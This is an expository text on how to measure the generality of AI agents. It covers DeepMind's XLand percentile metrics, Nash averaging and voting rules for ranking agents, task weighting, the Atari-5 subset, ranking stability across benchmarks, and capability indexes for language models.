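Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the previous generation's best agent. The first two generations trained with self reward-play, which rewarded an agent for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This pushed the agent to explore and to change things, but gave it no reason to stay in a rewarding state. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

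| Test result | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

Participation barely changed over the last three generations, while the 10th percentile more than tripled. The second-generation agent earned some reward on nine out of ten tasks, but often not much. Its median of 79% does not show this, which is a good reason to report the low percentiles.

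The final agent's failures were close to all-or-nothing. It earned no reward on about 5% of tasks and scored at least 82% on about 90%, which leaves only about 5% in between. (The chart in DeepMind's announcement gives slightly lower figures for the final agent, with 94% participation and a median of 110%.)

### Scores above 100%

By the formula, no agent in the population can score more than 1, because the reference is the best result that the population can guarantee. The median of 112% was possible because the team calculated the reference from the 7 test co-players, a population that didn't include the new agents. The team kept this reference fixed for all five generations so that their results would be comparable.

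A median of 112% means that, on about half the tasks, the final agent did at least 12% better than the best mixture of a few older and simpler agents. It doesn't show how close the agent came to perfect play. If the older agents could guarantee reward on only 50 of a game's 900 steps, an agent that got reward on 56 would score 112%.

This also affects comparisons between types of game. The final agent had higher normalised scores on more competitive games and on games with more relations to keep track of. Stooke and colleagues read this as the greatest improvement on the most challenging tasks. That is a fair description of improvement over the older agents, but it doesn't show that the new agent plays hard games better than easy ones, because the older agents may have been worse at the hard ones.

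Results on 42 hand-written tasks give a rough idea of absolute performance. The final agent's average return on them was 585, or 65% of the 900-step ceiling. No agent can reach the ceiling on most tasks, so it was at least 65% of the way to perfect play. The team then trained the agent on some of these tasks for about 30 minutes each, which raised its average return on them from 39% of the ceiling to 77%. On those tasks, at least, a better player could earn about twice as much as the agent did before the extra training. A reference based only on agents without that training would not have shown this.

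### What counts as participation

An agent participates in a task if it earns a reward in just one of 900 time steps, so participating can mean little. In Stop Rolling, one of the hand-written tasks, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns a reward while the sphere is neither in its grip nor on the floor at the bottom. The best fourth-generation agent kept lifting and dropping the sphere, and earned its rewards while the sphere was falling. The fifth-generation agent often trapped the sphere against a wall and earned rewards for the rest of the episode. Both agents participate in the task, and only the normalised score distinguishes them.

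An agent can participate in some tasks by doing nothing. Stay Where You Spawn, for example, rewards the agent for remaining where it started. Goals in the generated games can also include negative conditions, such as not being near an object, and some of these may hold from the first step. Participation is useful for detecting total failure, but high participation doesn't show that an agent can do the tasks.

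The team examined the test tasks on which none of their agents ever scored. Nearly all of these required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one other task, a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach. The team judged that even a human could not do these tasks. When these tasks were excluded, the final agent's participation was 100%. DeepMind's announcement calls the exceptions a handful, although 5% of the test set is nearly 600 tasks.

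The team removed tasks it judged impossible from the test set, which is reasonable, but it made that judgment after seeing which tasks the agents failed. The agent also failed at a similar task that was possible. In the hand-written task Make Follow Easy, it has to lead a co-player to a certain floor, and the co-player follows it around. The agent never scored on its first attempts and learned the task only after the 30 minutes of extra training. It had lacked the skill of getting a co-player to go somewhere, and the tasks left in the test set no longer required that skill.

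The final agent participated in 36 of the 42 hand-written tasks (86%). The six it failed included herding a co-player towards some objects, crossing a wide gap and using objects to climb to a higher floor. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a human could easily do tasks like these, but that they are far from anything in the training data because the generator excluded worlds in which a player would need to build a ramp. It adds that slightly broader training would probably fix the problem. That seems plausible, but it also means that the 100% applies only to the kinds of task the generator produced.

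### The metric as a training signal

The percentiles also helped decide which agents to keep. The team trained several agents at once, compared them at intervals on a separate validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs, and replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. The validation set's population began with only the motionless and the random co-player. The best agent of each generation then joined it, so the reference population changed from one generation to the next.

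The selection rule was much simpler than the full metric. It used participation in the first two generations, then compared agents only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. An agent could replace another if it scored at least as high at all three and the sum of its three scores was more than 1% higher.

Suppose one agent scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at these percentiles and another scores 0.5, 0.62 and 0.95. The second can replace the first because its total is 2.07 against 2.0. This is true even if the second agent's 5th percentile is 0 and the first's is 0.4, although the full rule would not rank the second higher. From the third generation on, an agent could therefore start failing completely on a few per cent of tasks without any effect on its selection, despite the team's first aim.

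The team's most important comparisons came at the end of each generation, when it had to choose one agent for the next generation to imitate. A rule that leaves many pairs of agents unranked can't always pick one, so the team used a single number. In the first two generations it chose the agent with the highest participation, and after that the one with the highest 10th percentile.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* compares an agent without this kind of selection to a student who keeps advancing in the subjects she likes and neglects the others. The experiments gave the idea some support, since the best of eight agents trained without selection scored about 20% lower at the 10th percentile. The team also filtered out training tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent, and removing only this filter lowered the score much more, by about 65%. Selection also adjusted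 the filter's settings, so the 20% drop doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for breadth.

The test and validation sets shared no worlds or games, so the agent could not have done well by memorising the test. But the team had selected it for high percentiles on very similar tasks. An agent selected for its mean return might be just as capable overall and still do worse on the percentile metric.

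### Breadth inside XLand

An agent could score well on this metric and still be unable to do anything outside XLand. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his personal views, wrote in *Building agents that know how to experiment*, an issue of his AI alignment newsletter, that the research was impressive but that he expected the agents to fail in any environment that did not look very similar to XLand. He also expected them to fail at goals that XLand's four relations can't express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other. He thought the agents had learned general strategies for one class of games, not how to solve problems in general.

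The metric can't settle this question, because all its scores come from XLand games. It is good evidence that the final agent was broad within that class, since the agent scored low on only about a tenth of a varied test set. A single trained agent had to play thousands of new games, whereas Atari's usual metrics measure how well one method can learn many games separately.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XLand-MiniGrid* that XLand is not publicly available, so outside researchers can't check the results or test their own agents in the same way. The team built an open alternative on a two-dimensional grid, with ready-made sets of up to three million tasks. Its task generator closely follows the one DeepMind used for AdA, a later XLand agent. In the team's main experiments, the goals and rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by trial and error.

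## Weighting tasks by a game between agents and tasks

The usual Atari summaries count every game equally, and XLand's designers chose their own mix of tasks. In both cases, an agent's score depends partly on how often each kind of task appears in the test. Nash averaging sets the weights through a game between a player who picks agents and an opponent who picks tasks that those agents find hard, so the test's designer doesn't choose the weights.

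### What copies do to a rating

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed the method in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) to deal with redundant tasks and agents. In one of their examples, a designer adds a near copy of an existing task.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near copy of task 3 | Mean of first three | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
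| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

Agent A goes from first to last and agent C from last to first, although the extra task tests nothing new.

Copies of agents cause similar trouble when agents play each other. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player a rating based on wins and losses. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted chance that i wins is

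P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. Researchers also use Elo ratings to compare language models.

A single rating per player can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three get the same rating, which implies a 50% chance in every match. Adding a second copy of C then lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by 63, because C usually beats A and loses to B.

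Cycles also occur among real programs. One version of AlphaGo won 70% of its games against a second version. The second version beat a program called Zen essentially every time, but Zen won 60% of its games against the first version. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Copies can distort Elo even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time.

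A rating method has clone invariance if adding copies of an agent or a task leaves the other ratings unchanged. Elo ratings and plain averages don't have this property.

### How Nash averaging works

The calculation starts from a score matrix S, with a row for each agent and a column for each task, so that Sᵢⱼ is agent i's score on task j. One player chooses weights p for the agents to make the expected score as high as possible. The opponent chooses weights q for the tasks to make it as low as possible:

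expected score = sum of pᵢ × Sᵢⱼ × qⱼ over all agents i and tasks j

At a Nash equilibrium (the same idea that sets XLand's reference scores), neither can do better by changing only their own weights. An agent's Nash average is its mean score under the opponent's equilibrium weights:

Nash average of agent i = sum of Sᵢⱼ × qⱼ over all tasks j

Here is a made-up example with two agents and two tasks.

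| Agent | Maze | Puzzle | Plain mean | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The opponent puts 40% of the weight on the maze and 60% on the puzzle. More weight on the puzzle would raise the specialist's score above 0.6, and more weight on the maze would raise the generalist's score above 0.6, so either change would help the player who picks agents.

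If the designer adds eight copies of the maze, the plain means become 0.725 for the generalist and 0.1 for the specialist. The Nash averages both stay at 0.6, because the opponent spreads the same 40% over nine mazes. This clone invariance is intended, but it is awkward for a measure of generality, because an agent that fails nine tasks out of ten ties with one that does fairly well on all ten.

The tie is reasonable only if the nine mazes test a single ability. Nash averaging treats tasks as copies if each agent in the comparison gets the same score on all of them, even if the tasks call for different abilities. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using a diverse set of agents.

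A game can have more than one equilibrium. With nine mazes, for instance, the opponent could put the whole 40% on one of them. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as the game allows, and prove that it is unique.

The method also works when agents play each other, with match results in place of task scores. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three agents that behave like rock, paper and scissors, plus a copy of the third. The entries are log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the row agent's chance of winning, so 4.6 means a 99% chance.

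| Agent | vs A | vs B | vs C₁ | vs C₂ | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| C₁ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before C is copied, every agent has a plain average of 0 and an equilibrium weight of one third. Adding the copy wrongly puts B first by plain average. Any division of C's one-third weight between its two copies is an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy rule gives each copy one sixth. A's Nash average is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, as before.

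### A human tied for first on Atari

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results on 54 Atari games for 20 agents, including DQN, several of its successors, a human player and a random player. They rescaled the scores on each game so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, much like the inter-algorithm scores of Bellemare and colleagues. By plain average, the best agent scored 0.755 and the human came eighth with 0.470. By Nash average, the human and four other agents tied for first with 0.354.

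Only five games carried any weight: Double Dunk (32%), Centipede (29%), Private Eye (about 21%), Asterix (13%) and Montezuma's Revenge (about 5%). Most agents did very badly on some of these. The average scaled score on Private Eye was 0.079, and since the best agent gets a 1, the other 19 must have averaged about 0.03.

The team thought agents had appeared superhuman because the Atari suite has many games that current agents do well on and fewer that test specifically human skills. They took the tie as a sign that no agent had yet surpassed human performance.

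The tie is weak evidence for this. In any equilibrium, all the agents with positive weight have the same score, because the player would otherwise drop the lower-scoring ones. The human was therefore certain to tie for first once it had any weight. The data only determined whether the human got any weight, which requires much less than matching the best agents overall. In the maze example, the specialist gets a weight of 20% just by being the best at the puzzle.

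Calling the suite skewed also requires some idea of a balanced suite. The equilibrium mix is a poor candidate because it gives no weight to 49 of the 54 games. A more modest conclusion is that agents of the time were still far behind people on some games, which an equal-weight average hid. Human-normalised scores for each game show this more directly. Agent57 later passed the usual human score on every game, so it would rank above the human under any weighting, and adding it would break the human's tie for first.

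### Few tasks, sudden jumps and no say for the user

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the Atari analysis with eight agents and found a four-way tie at 0.389. Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture received all the weight, so scores on the other 50 games did not enter the final averages. When they added a human and a random player, the human replaced one of the four agents in the tie, and all the weight went to Breakout and three new games, Asterix, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge. The weights therefore depend heavily on which players are included.

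Nash averaging produced the same concentration on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. GPT-4 came first on seven of the tasks. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, web shopping, and the rest on a household task, which left GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a serious fault, because a measure of generality should reward an agent for leading on seven of eight tasks.

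Nash averaging also lets one hard task limit every agent's score, as judging agents by their worst task does. If no agent scores more than 0.01 on some task, no agent can have a Nash average above 0.01, because the opponent can always put all the weight on that task. Rescaling each task's scores by the best agent's score avoids this but hides how poor that best score is. Using raw scores is worse, because on Atari the opponent would put all the weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000.

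Users cannot mark a task as important in Nash averaging. Someone who cares twice as much about driving as about chess could include the driving task twice in an ordinary average, but in Nash averaging the second copy has no effect. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that a user may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

A tiny change in the data can also make the ratings jump. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins slightly more than half its games against A, the three form a cycle and all have a Nash average of 0. If A wins slightly more than half instead, no agent beats A, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's rating drops to −1.5 in log-odds. Balduzzi and colleagues do prove a weaker form of stability, which is that a mix of agents that is unbeatable on average stays close to unbeatable after a small change.

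### Letting the tasks vote

Lanctot and colleagues proposed treating each task as a voter. On Atari, each of the 54 games yields a ranking of the agents by score, and a voting rule combines these rankings. The method never compares scores from different games, so the scores need no rescaling. It also lets the user give an important task extra votes.

The team tried nine voting rules on the eight Atari agents, and Rainbow came first under all of them. Rainbow was also the Condorcet winner, meaning that against every other agent it was ahead on more games than it was behind. It was still the Condorcet winner after the team added the human and the random player, and the order of the original eight agents barely changed.

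Of the nine rules, only ranked pairs, Schulze's method and maximal lotteries protect against copied agents. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries. For each pair of agents, this rule counts the tasks on which the first agent is ahead and subtracts those on which it is behind. It treats the table of these differences as a game between two players who each pick an agent, and the agents with weight in the equilibrium are the winners. A Condorcet winner always wins under this rule. If two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, combining them does not change the result. No voting rule that avoids probabilities can guarantee both properties.

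Voting is not clone-invariant for tasks. Nine copies of a maze count as nine votes, so the result again depends on which tasks the designer selects. Voting also ignores the size of a win. An agent that scores 0.51 on six tasks and 0 on the other four beats an agent that scores 0.5 on all ten, by six votes to four.

### Other ways to set up the game

The method that Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deviation Ratings* still takes the size of score differences into account and still protects ratings against copies of both agents and tasks. It allows any number of players, whose interests need not be directly opposed. To rate language models, they used a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. Each model player's payoff is their model's score on the task minus the other model's score, and the task player's payoff is the size of that difference. The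 task player therefore favours tasks that separate the models, and gains nothing from a task that every model fails.

The method looks for a joint plan that assigns a probability to every combination of choices. The plan must be a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain on average by ignoring it and always making the same choice. A model's deviation rating is the average change in payoff from always picking that model, so it is never above 0. Many plans may qualify, so the method makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats for the rest.

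On LiveBench, a test with 18 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each was strong on a different task; Gemini's was summarising, for example. Marris and colleagues consider such ties reasonable, because ranking models with different strengths requires further assumptions. The user still can't set the task weights, and the scores must be on comparable scales across tasks. Multiplying every model's score on a task by 10 can change the ratings, although adding 10 does not.

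*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with Nash averaging's hostile opponent. Each player only has to rank their options for each choice the other might make. A voting rule then combines these rankings into a best response to the other player's mix of choices. The team tested the method on eight Atari agents, giving each one of four grades on each game. Rainbow was the strongest even though the opponent chose the games, whereas Nash averaging had put it in a four-way tie.

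This approach needs no rescaling, but like other voting methods it ignores the size of a win. The equilibrium can also be much harder to compute than in Nash averaging. Protection against copies depends on the voting rule. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, does not provide it.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, addressed the sudden jumps with a method called NashEval. It adds a penalty to the game that makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that small changes in people's preferences between agents produce only small changes in the weights. NashEval learns a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users, from incomplete records of those preferences.

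Penalising the squared weights is common, but it breaks exact clone invariance. Splitting a weight between two copies of an agent lowers the penalty, so the pair receives more weight than a single agent would. NashEval is designed to choose a suitable agent for each context, and its lists of winners do not identify the most general agent.

### Ranking agents from limited tests

The guarantees for Nash averaging and the voting rules assume a complete table of accurate scores, which can be expensive to produce. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (January 2026) compared how quickly methods find the right ranking from noisy samples. In each round, a method picks a task and two agents, sees one score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The ranking's error runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the method misses top agents or puts them in the wrong order.

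This procedure works with any ranking rule, but the rule's guarantees hold only approximately until the tester has collected enough data. The tester also goes without a complete score table, which is the surest way to see where an agent fails.

On the Atari data, the average error for the top three agents over 10,000 rounds was 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization, which adjusts ratings to agree with as many pairwise comparisons as possible. It was 0.033 for Elo and 0.241 for Nash averaging. But error was measured against the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings from the individual games, which is itself the result of a voting rule. Nash averaging ignores most of the games, so it was always likely to do badly by that standard.

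Another experiment tested the effect of copies. It used artificial scores for eight agents on 50 tasks, added eight near copies of randomly chosen agents, and measured the error among the original eight. These are the results for methods that recalculate the ranking from all the data so far.

| Method | Error without copies | Error with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.017 |
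| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.178 |

The three methods with a theoretical guarantee against copies did worse than the two without one. A version of Nash averaging that updates its weights gradually did much better. Its error after the copies were added was 0.019, close to Elo's.

All three guarantees assume complete data, which the methods did not have here. The guarantee for Nash averaging also requires exact copies, while those for the two voting rules extend to near copies like these, which ranked next to the original on every task. Adding the copies also doubled the number of agents without increasing the number of rounds, which probably explains part of the rise in error. The test was also fairly easy for Elo, because the artificial tasks were noisy versions of one true ranking, so the agents did not form strong cycles,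 and choosing which agents to copy at random did not favour any agent. Someone who deliberately entered many copies of one rival, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, could distort Elo ratings much more.

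## How the choice and weighting of tasks changes the result

Most test designers set the weights of their tasks, often without meaning to. Choosing a reference score can change these weights. Suppose agent X scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and agent Y scores 20 on both. Dividing each score by X's score on the same task gives X an average of 1 and Y an average of 1.25, so Y ranks higher. Dividing by Y's scores instead swaps the averages and reverses the ranking.

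| Scale | X's scores | Y's scores | X's mean | Y's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 10, 40 | 20, 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Divided by X's scores | 1, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Divided by Y's scores | 0.5, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Each agent wins by 1.25 to 1 when the other supplies the reference scores. Philip Fleming and John Wallace described this problem in 1986, in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*. At the time, engineers compared computers by dividing their running times on a set of programs by those of a reference machine, and the choice of reference machine could decide the winner.

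Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean instead. X gets √(10 × 40) = 20 and Y gets √(20 × 20) = 20, so they tie. Normalizing each task by a reference score divides both geometric means by the same number, so it can't change the ranking.

The geometric mean still weights the tasks in a particular way, because it gives the same credit for a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 as for one from 0.5 to 1. A tester can stop a single zero from making the whole mean zero by adding a small constant to every score, but the choice of constant can change which agent ranks higher. With 1 added, an agent that scores 0 and 100 beats one that scores 5 and 5 by about 10 to 6, but with 0.01 added, it loses by about 1 to 5.

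Human-normalised scores subtract the random player's score before dividing. Ranking agents by the geometric mean removes the effect of the divisor, but a different random score can still change the ranking. An agent that plays worse than random also has a negative score, for which the geometric mean may not exist.

With ordinary weighted averages, the gap between two agents is

score of X − score of Y = w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + …

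where w₁ is the weight of task 1, and x₁ and y₁ are the two agents' scores on it. If X is better on every task, it wins under any positive weights. If each agent is better at something, some weights put X first and others put Y first. Dividing by X's scores in the example makes a point on task 1 worth four times as much as a point on task 2, which is enough to put Y ahead.

### Five Atari games in place of 57

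Choosing only a few tasks gives all the others a weight of zero. Atari researchers often do this to save money. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimated that reproducing one run of Agent57 on all 57 games would take over 21,000 hours of GPU time and cost at least $30,000. Researchers who can't afford this usually pick their own games, which can bias the results and makes papers hard to compare.

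Aitchison and colleagues looked for a few Atari games that would predict an agent's median human-normalised score on the full set of games. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and put the scores on a logarithmic scale. They tried every set of five games, about 3.8 million sets. For each set, they used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the median, and they kept the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit. Atari-3 is the best three of these five games, and Atari-10 is all five plus five more.

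| Set | Games | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-3 | Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | Atari-3 plus Double Dunk and Q*bert | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | Atari-5 plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| Early DQN set | Seven games, including Pong and Breakout | 0.756 | 38.9% |

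R² is the share of the variation in the median that the prediction accounts for. Name This Game alone predicts the median better than the seven games in DeepMind's first DQN paper. Pong is a poor predictor because most algorithms reach its low maximum score.

The team also tried Atari-5 on a later paper that compared four algorithms. Its estimates of their median scores were 13% to 26% too low, and two algorithms, C51 and IQN, swapped places in the ranking. The team suspected that the paper had used different test settings. Dividing every score by Rainbow's score reduced the average error to under 7%, so Atari-5 seems better suited to comparing algorithms within a paper than to estimating their medians.

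Like the median, these small sets can hide an agent's failures. Atari-5 ranks MuZero above Agent57, by 2,091% to 1,817%, although MuZero fails on several games and Agent57 on none. Aitchison and colleagues found that the five games predict scores poorly on games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and recommended testing those separately. Many algorithms do no better than random play on such games, so scores on them reveal little about the median. Scores on Skiing even tend to be lower for algorithms that do well on Alien or Ms. Pacman. A measure of breadth particularly needs games like these because they reveal failures that the other games don't.

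The predictions also depend on researchers not tuning their agents to the five chosen games. In the past, a method that improved an agent's play on Phoenix usually helped on many other games too. Tuning to the five games may break that connection, letting the estimate rise without any improvement on the other 52. In the extreme case, an agent that plays only the five games well would get a high estimate even though its true median is near 0.

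To reduce this risk, the team set aside Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yar's Revenge for tuning. Some risk remains, because if researchers mainly publish and build on methods that happen to do well on Atari-5, the field as a whole will gradually tune to it.

It is safer to use the small set only for secondary questions. *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) proposed a new design for the part of an agent's network that processes the screen image, and based its main claim on the median over all 57 games. It used Atari-10 only to check that the design also helped a second algorithm, C51, whose score rose by about 70%.

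### How stable rankings are

Several studies have recalculated rankings using different selections of tasks from a benchmark, which is a standard test made up of tasks and a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across these 70 sets, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

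They found similar disagreement on Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle long inputs. Leaving out one of its tasks changed the winner in two of the four cases they reported. They also compared seven agents that had learned 46 Atari games from recorded play. The ranking on a single game had an average correlation of about 0.49 with the ranking by median score, which means the two rankings agree on the order of roughly three pairs of agents in four.

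Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of the same basic design, so some of these changes in rank were probably between models that performed about equally well. The results show that a narrow lead depends on the choice of tasks, but not that a different choice would put a weak model ahead of a much stronger one.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much reweighting tasks could change a benchmark's ranking of models. For benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, so it affects the average much as lowering the task's weight would. They then searched for the combination of weights that would change the overall ranking most.

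They compared this with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the rankings look random.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the way up or down |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

OpenLLM covers mathematics, science and common sense, while most GLUE tasks are much alike. Across the benchmarks, those with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. These results come from worst-case weightings, some of which nearly remove a task from the average. But even when no task on OpenLLM could lose more than half its weight relative to the others, 13% of model pairs swapped order and one model moved about 45 places out of a possible 99.

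A test of generality needs tasks that call for different abilities, but a stable ranking may only mean that the tasks all measure the same thing. Zhang and Hardt split ImageNet, an image-recognition test, into 20 "tasks", which made it no broader, and found that its ranking was one of the most stable.

Rankings can also change with which qualities a tester measures on each task. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on 57 academic subjects by accuracy, response time and output length, treating each measure as a voter. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two votes to one. When they searched over different sets of accuracy and efficiency measures, they found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

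Ranking models by their average position avoids cycles, but a model's rank then depends on which other models are included. In high school world history, the team added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, below GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5 and so lowered only Claude's position on speed relative to GPT-3.5. The team found such reversals in 44 subjects, but it was looking for them, so a typical new model might cause far fewer.

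The same study found conditions that prevent both problems. One is that the models can be ordered so that scores on each measure rise to one peak and then fall. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking in those cases, so a tester can check, at least in part, whether a single ranking makes sense.

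### Putting different tests on one scale

Language models rarely take all the same tests, and old tests become too easy for new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale. Their formula is

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%.

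The team fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, it gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. GPT-5's advantage is much larger on harder tests, so one old benchmark would understate it.

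The estimated rate of progress did not depend much on which benchmarks were included. When Ho and colleagues dropped some at random, 100 times over, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all of them. They did not test the ranking of models this way, however, and the choice of benchmarks still affects how much weight each skill gets. They acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, and that their collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning.

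A single capability number also doesn't show differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Two models with the same capability number can therefore fail at different things, which a reader can find out only by comparing predicted and actual scores.

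The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New results can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field, as they should on a measure of generality.

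But the index doesn't count a missing result as a failure, and a model needs only four results to be included. A specialist model could score highly by taking only four tests that suit it. Epoch AI makes this less likely by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

Different benchmarks rank language models fairly similarly. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A model that is far ahead of another on one set of benchmarks will therefore often be ahead on a different set, but models with close scores may change order.

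Some indexes explain how they choose their weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a separate index for each of several fields, such as law or healthcare, and weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field. The reason for these weights is clear, but a high score indicates usefulness in one field, not generality.

### Counting mastered domains

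The problem of weights also affects levels of generality, such as those of Morris and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. These levels classify agents without averaging their scores, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task or domain.

Counting the domains an agent has mastered gives each domain equal weight, so splitting a domain into several gives it more weight, just as adding near copies of a task does in an ordinary average. For example, an agent that has mastered algebra, geometry and statistics but can't drive or cook has mastered one of three domains if mathematics counts as one domain, but three of five if its branches count separately. Three of five would satisfy a requirement like Morris and colleagues' "most tasks".

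VTAB, a computer vision benchmark, has seven tasks with ordinary photographs, four with specialised images such as medical scans, and eight about the structure of a scene. Weighting every task equally gives specialised images 21% of the total score and scene structure 42%, while weighting the three categories equally gives each 33%. Dehghani and colleagues tested 32 models on VTAB and found that a different model came first in each category.

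Grouping benchmarks under familiar labels may not separate distinct abilities. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories, the opposite of what one would expect if each category measured a separate ability. The correlations came from relatively few observations, so they are only a reason to be cautious about relying on such labels.

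Counting domains is still useful for broad distinctions. AlphaGo is narrow on any sensible list of domains, although someone could raise its count by listing openings, midgames and endgames as separate skills. For agents near the boundary between two levels, the classification means little unless the list was fixed before anyone tested the agents.

### Generality relative to a distribution

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that generality has no meaning until someone specifies a task distribution. In the paper's framework, the agent has a limited budget of computing power, memory, experience, time and use of outside tools. Its generality is its expected performance:

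G(A) = average performance of agent A on tasks drawn from the distribution μ, within budget B

Majumdar also defines a stricter version, the highest score that the agent reaches with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, this is essentially the 10th percentile that DeepMind used for XLand.

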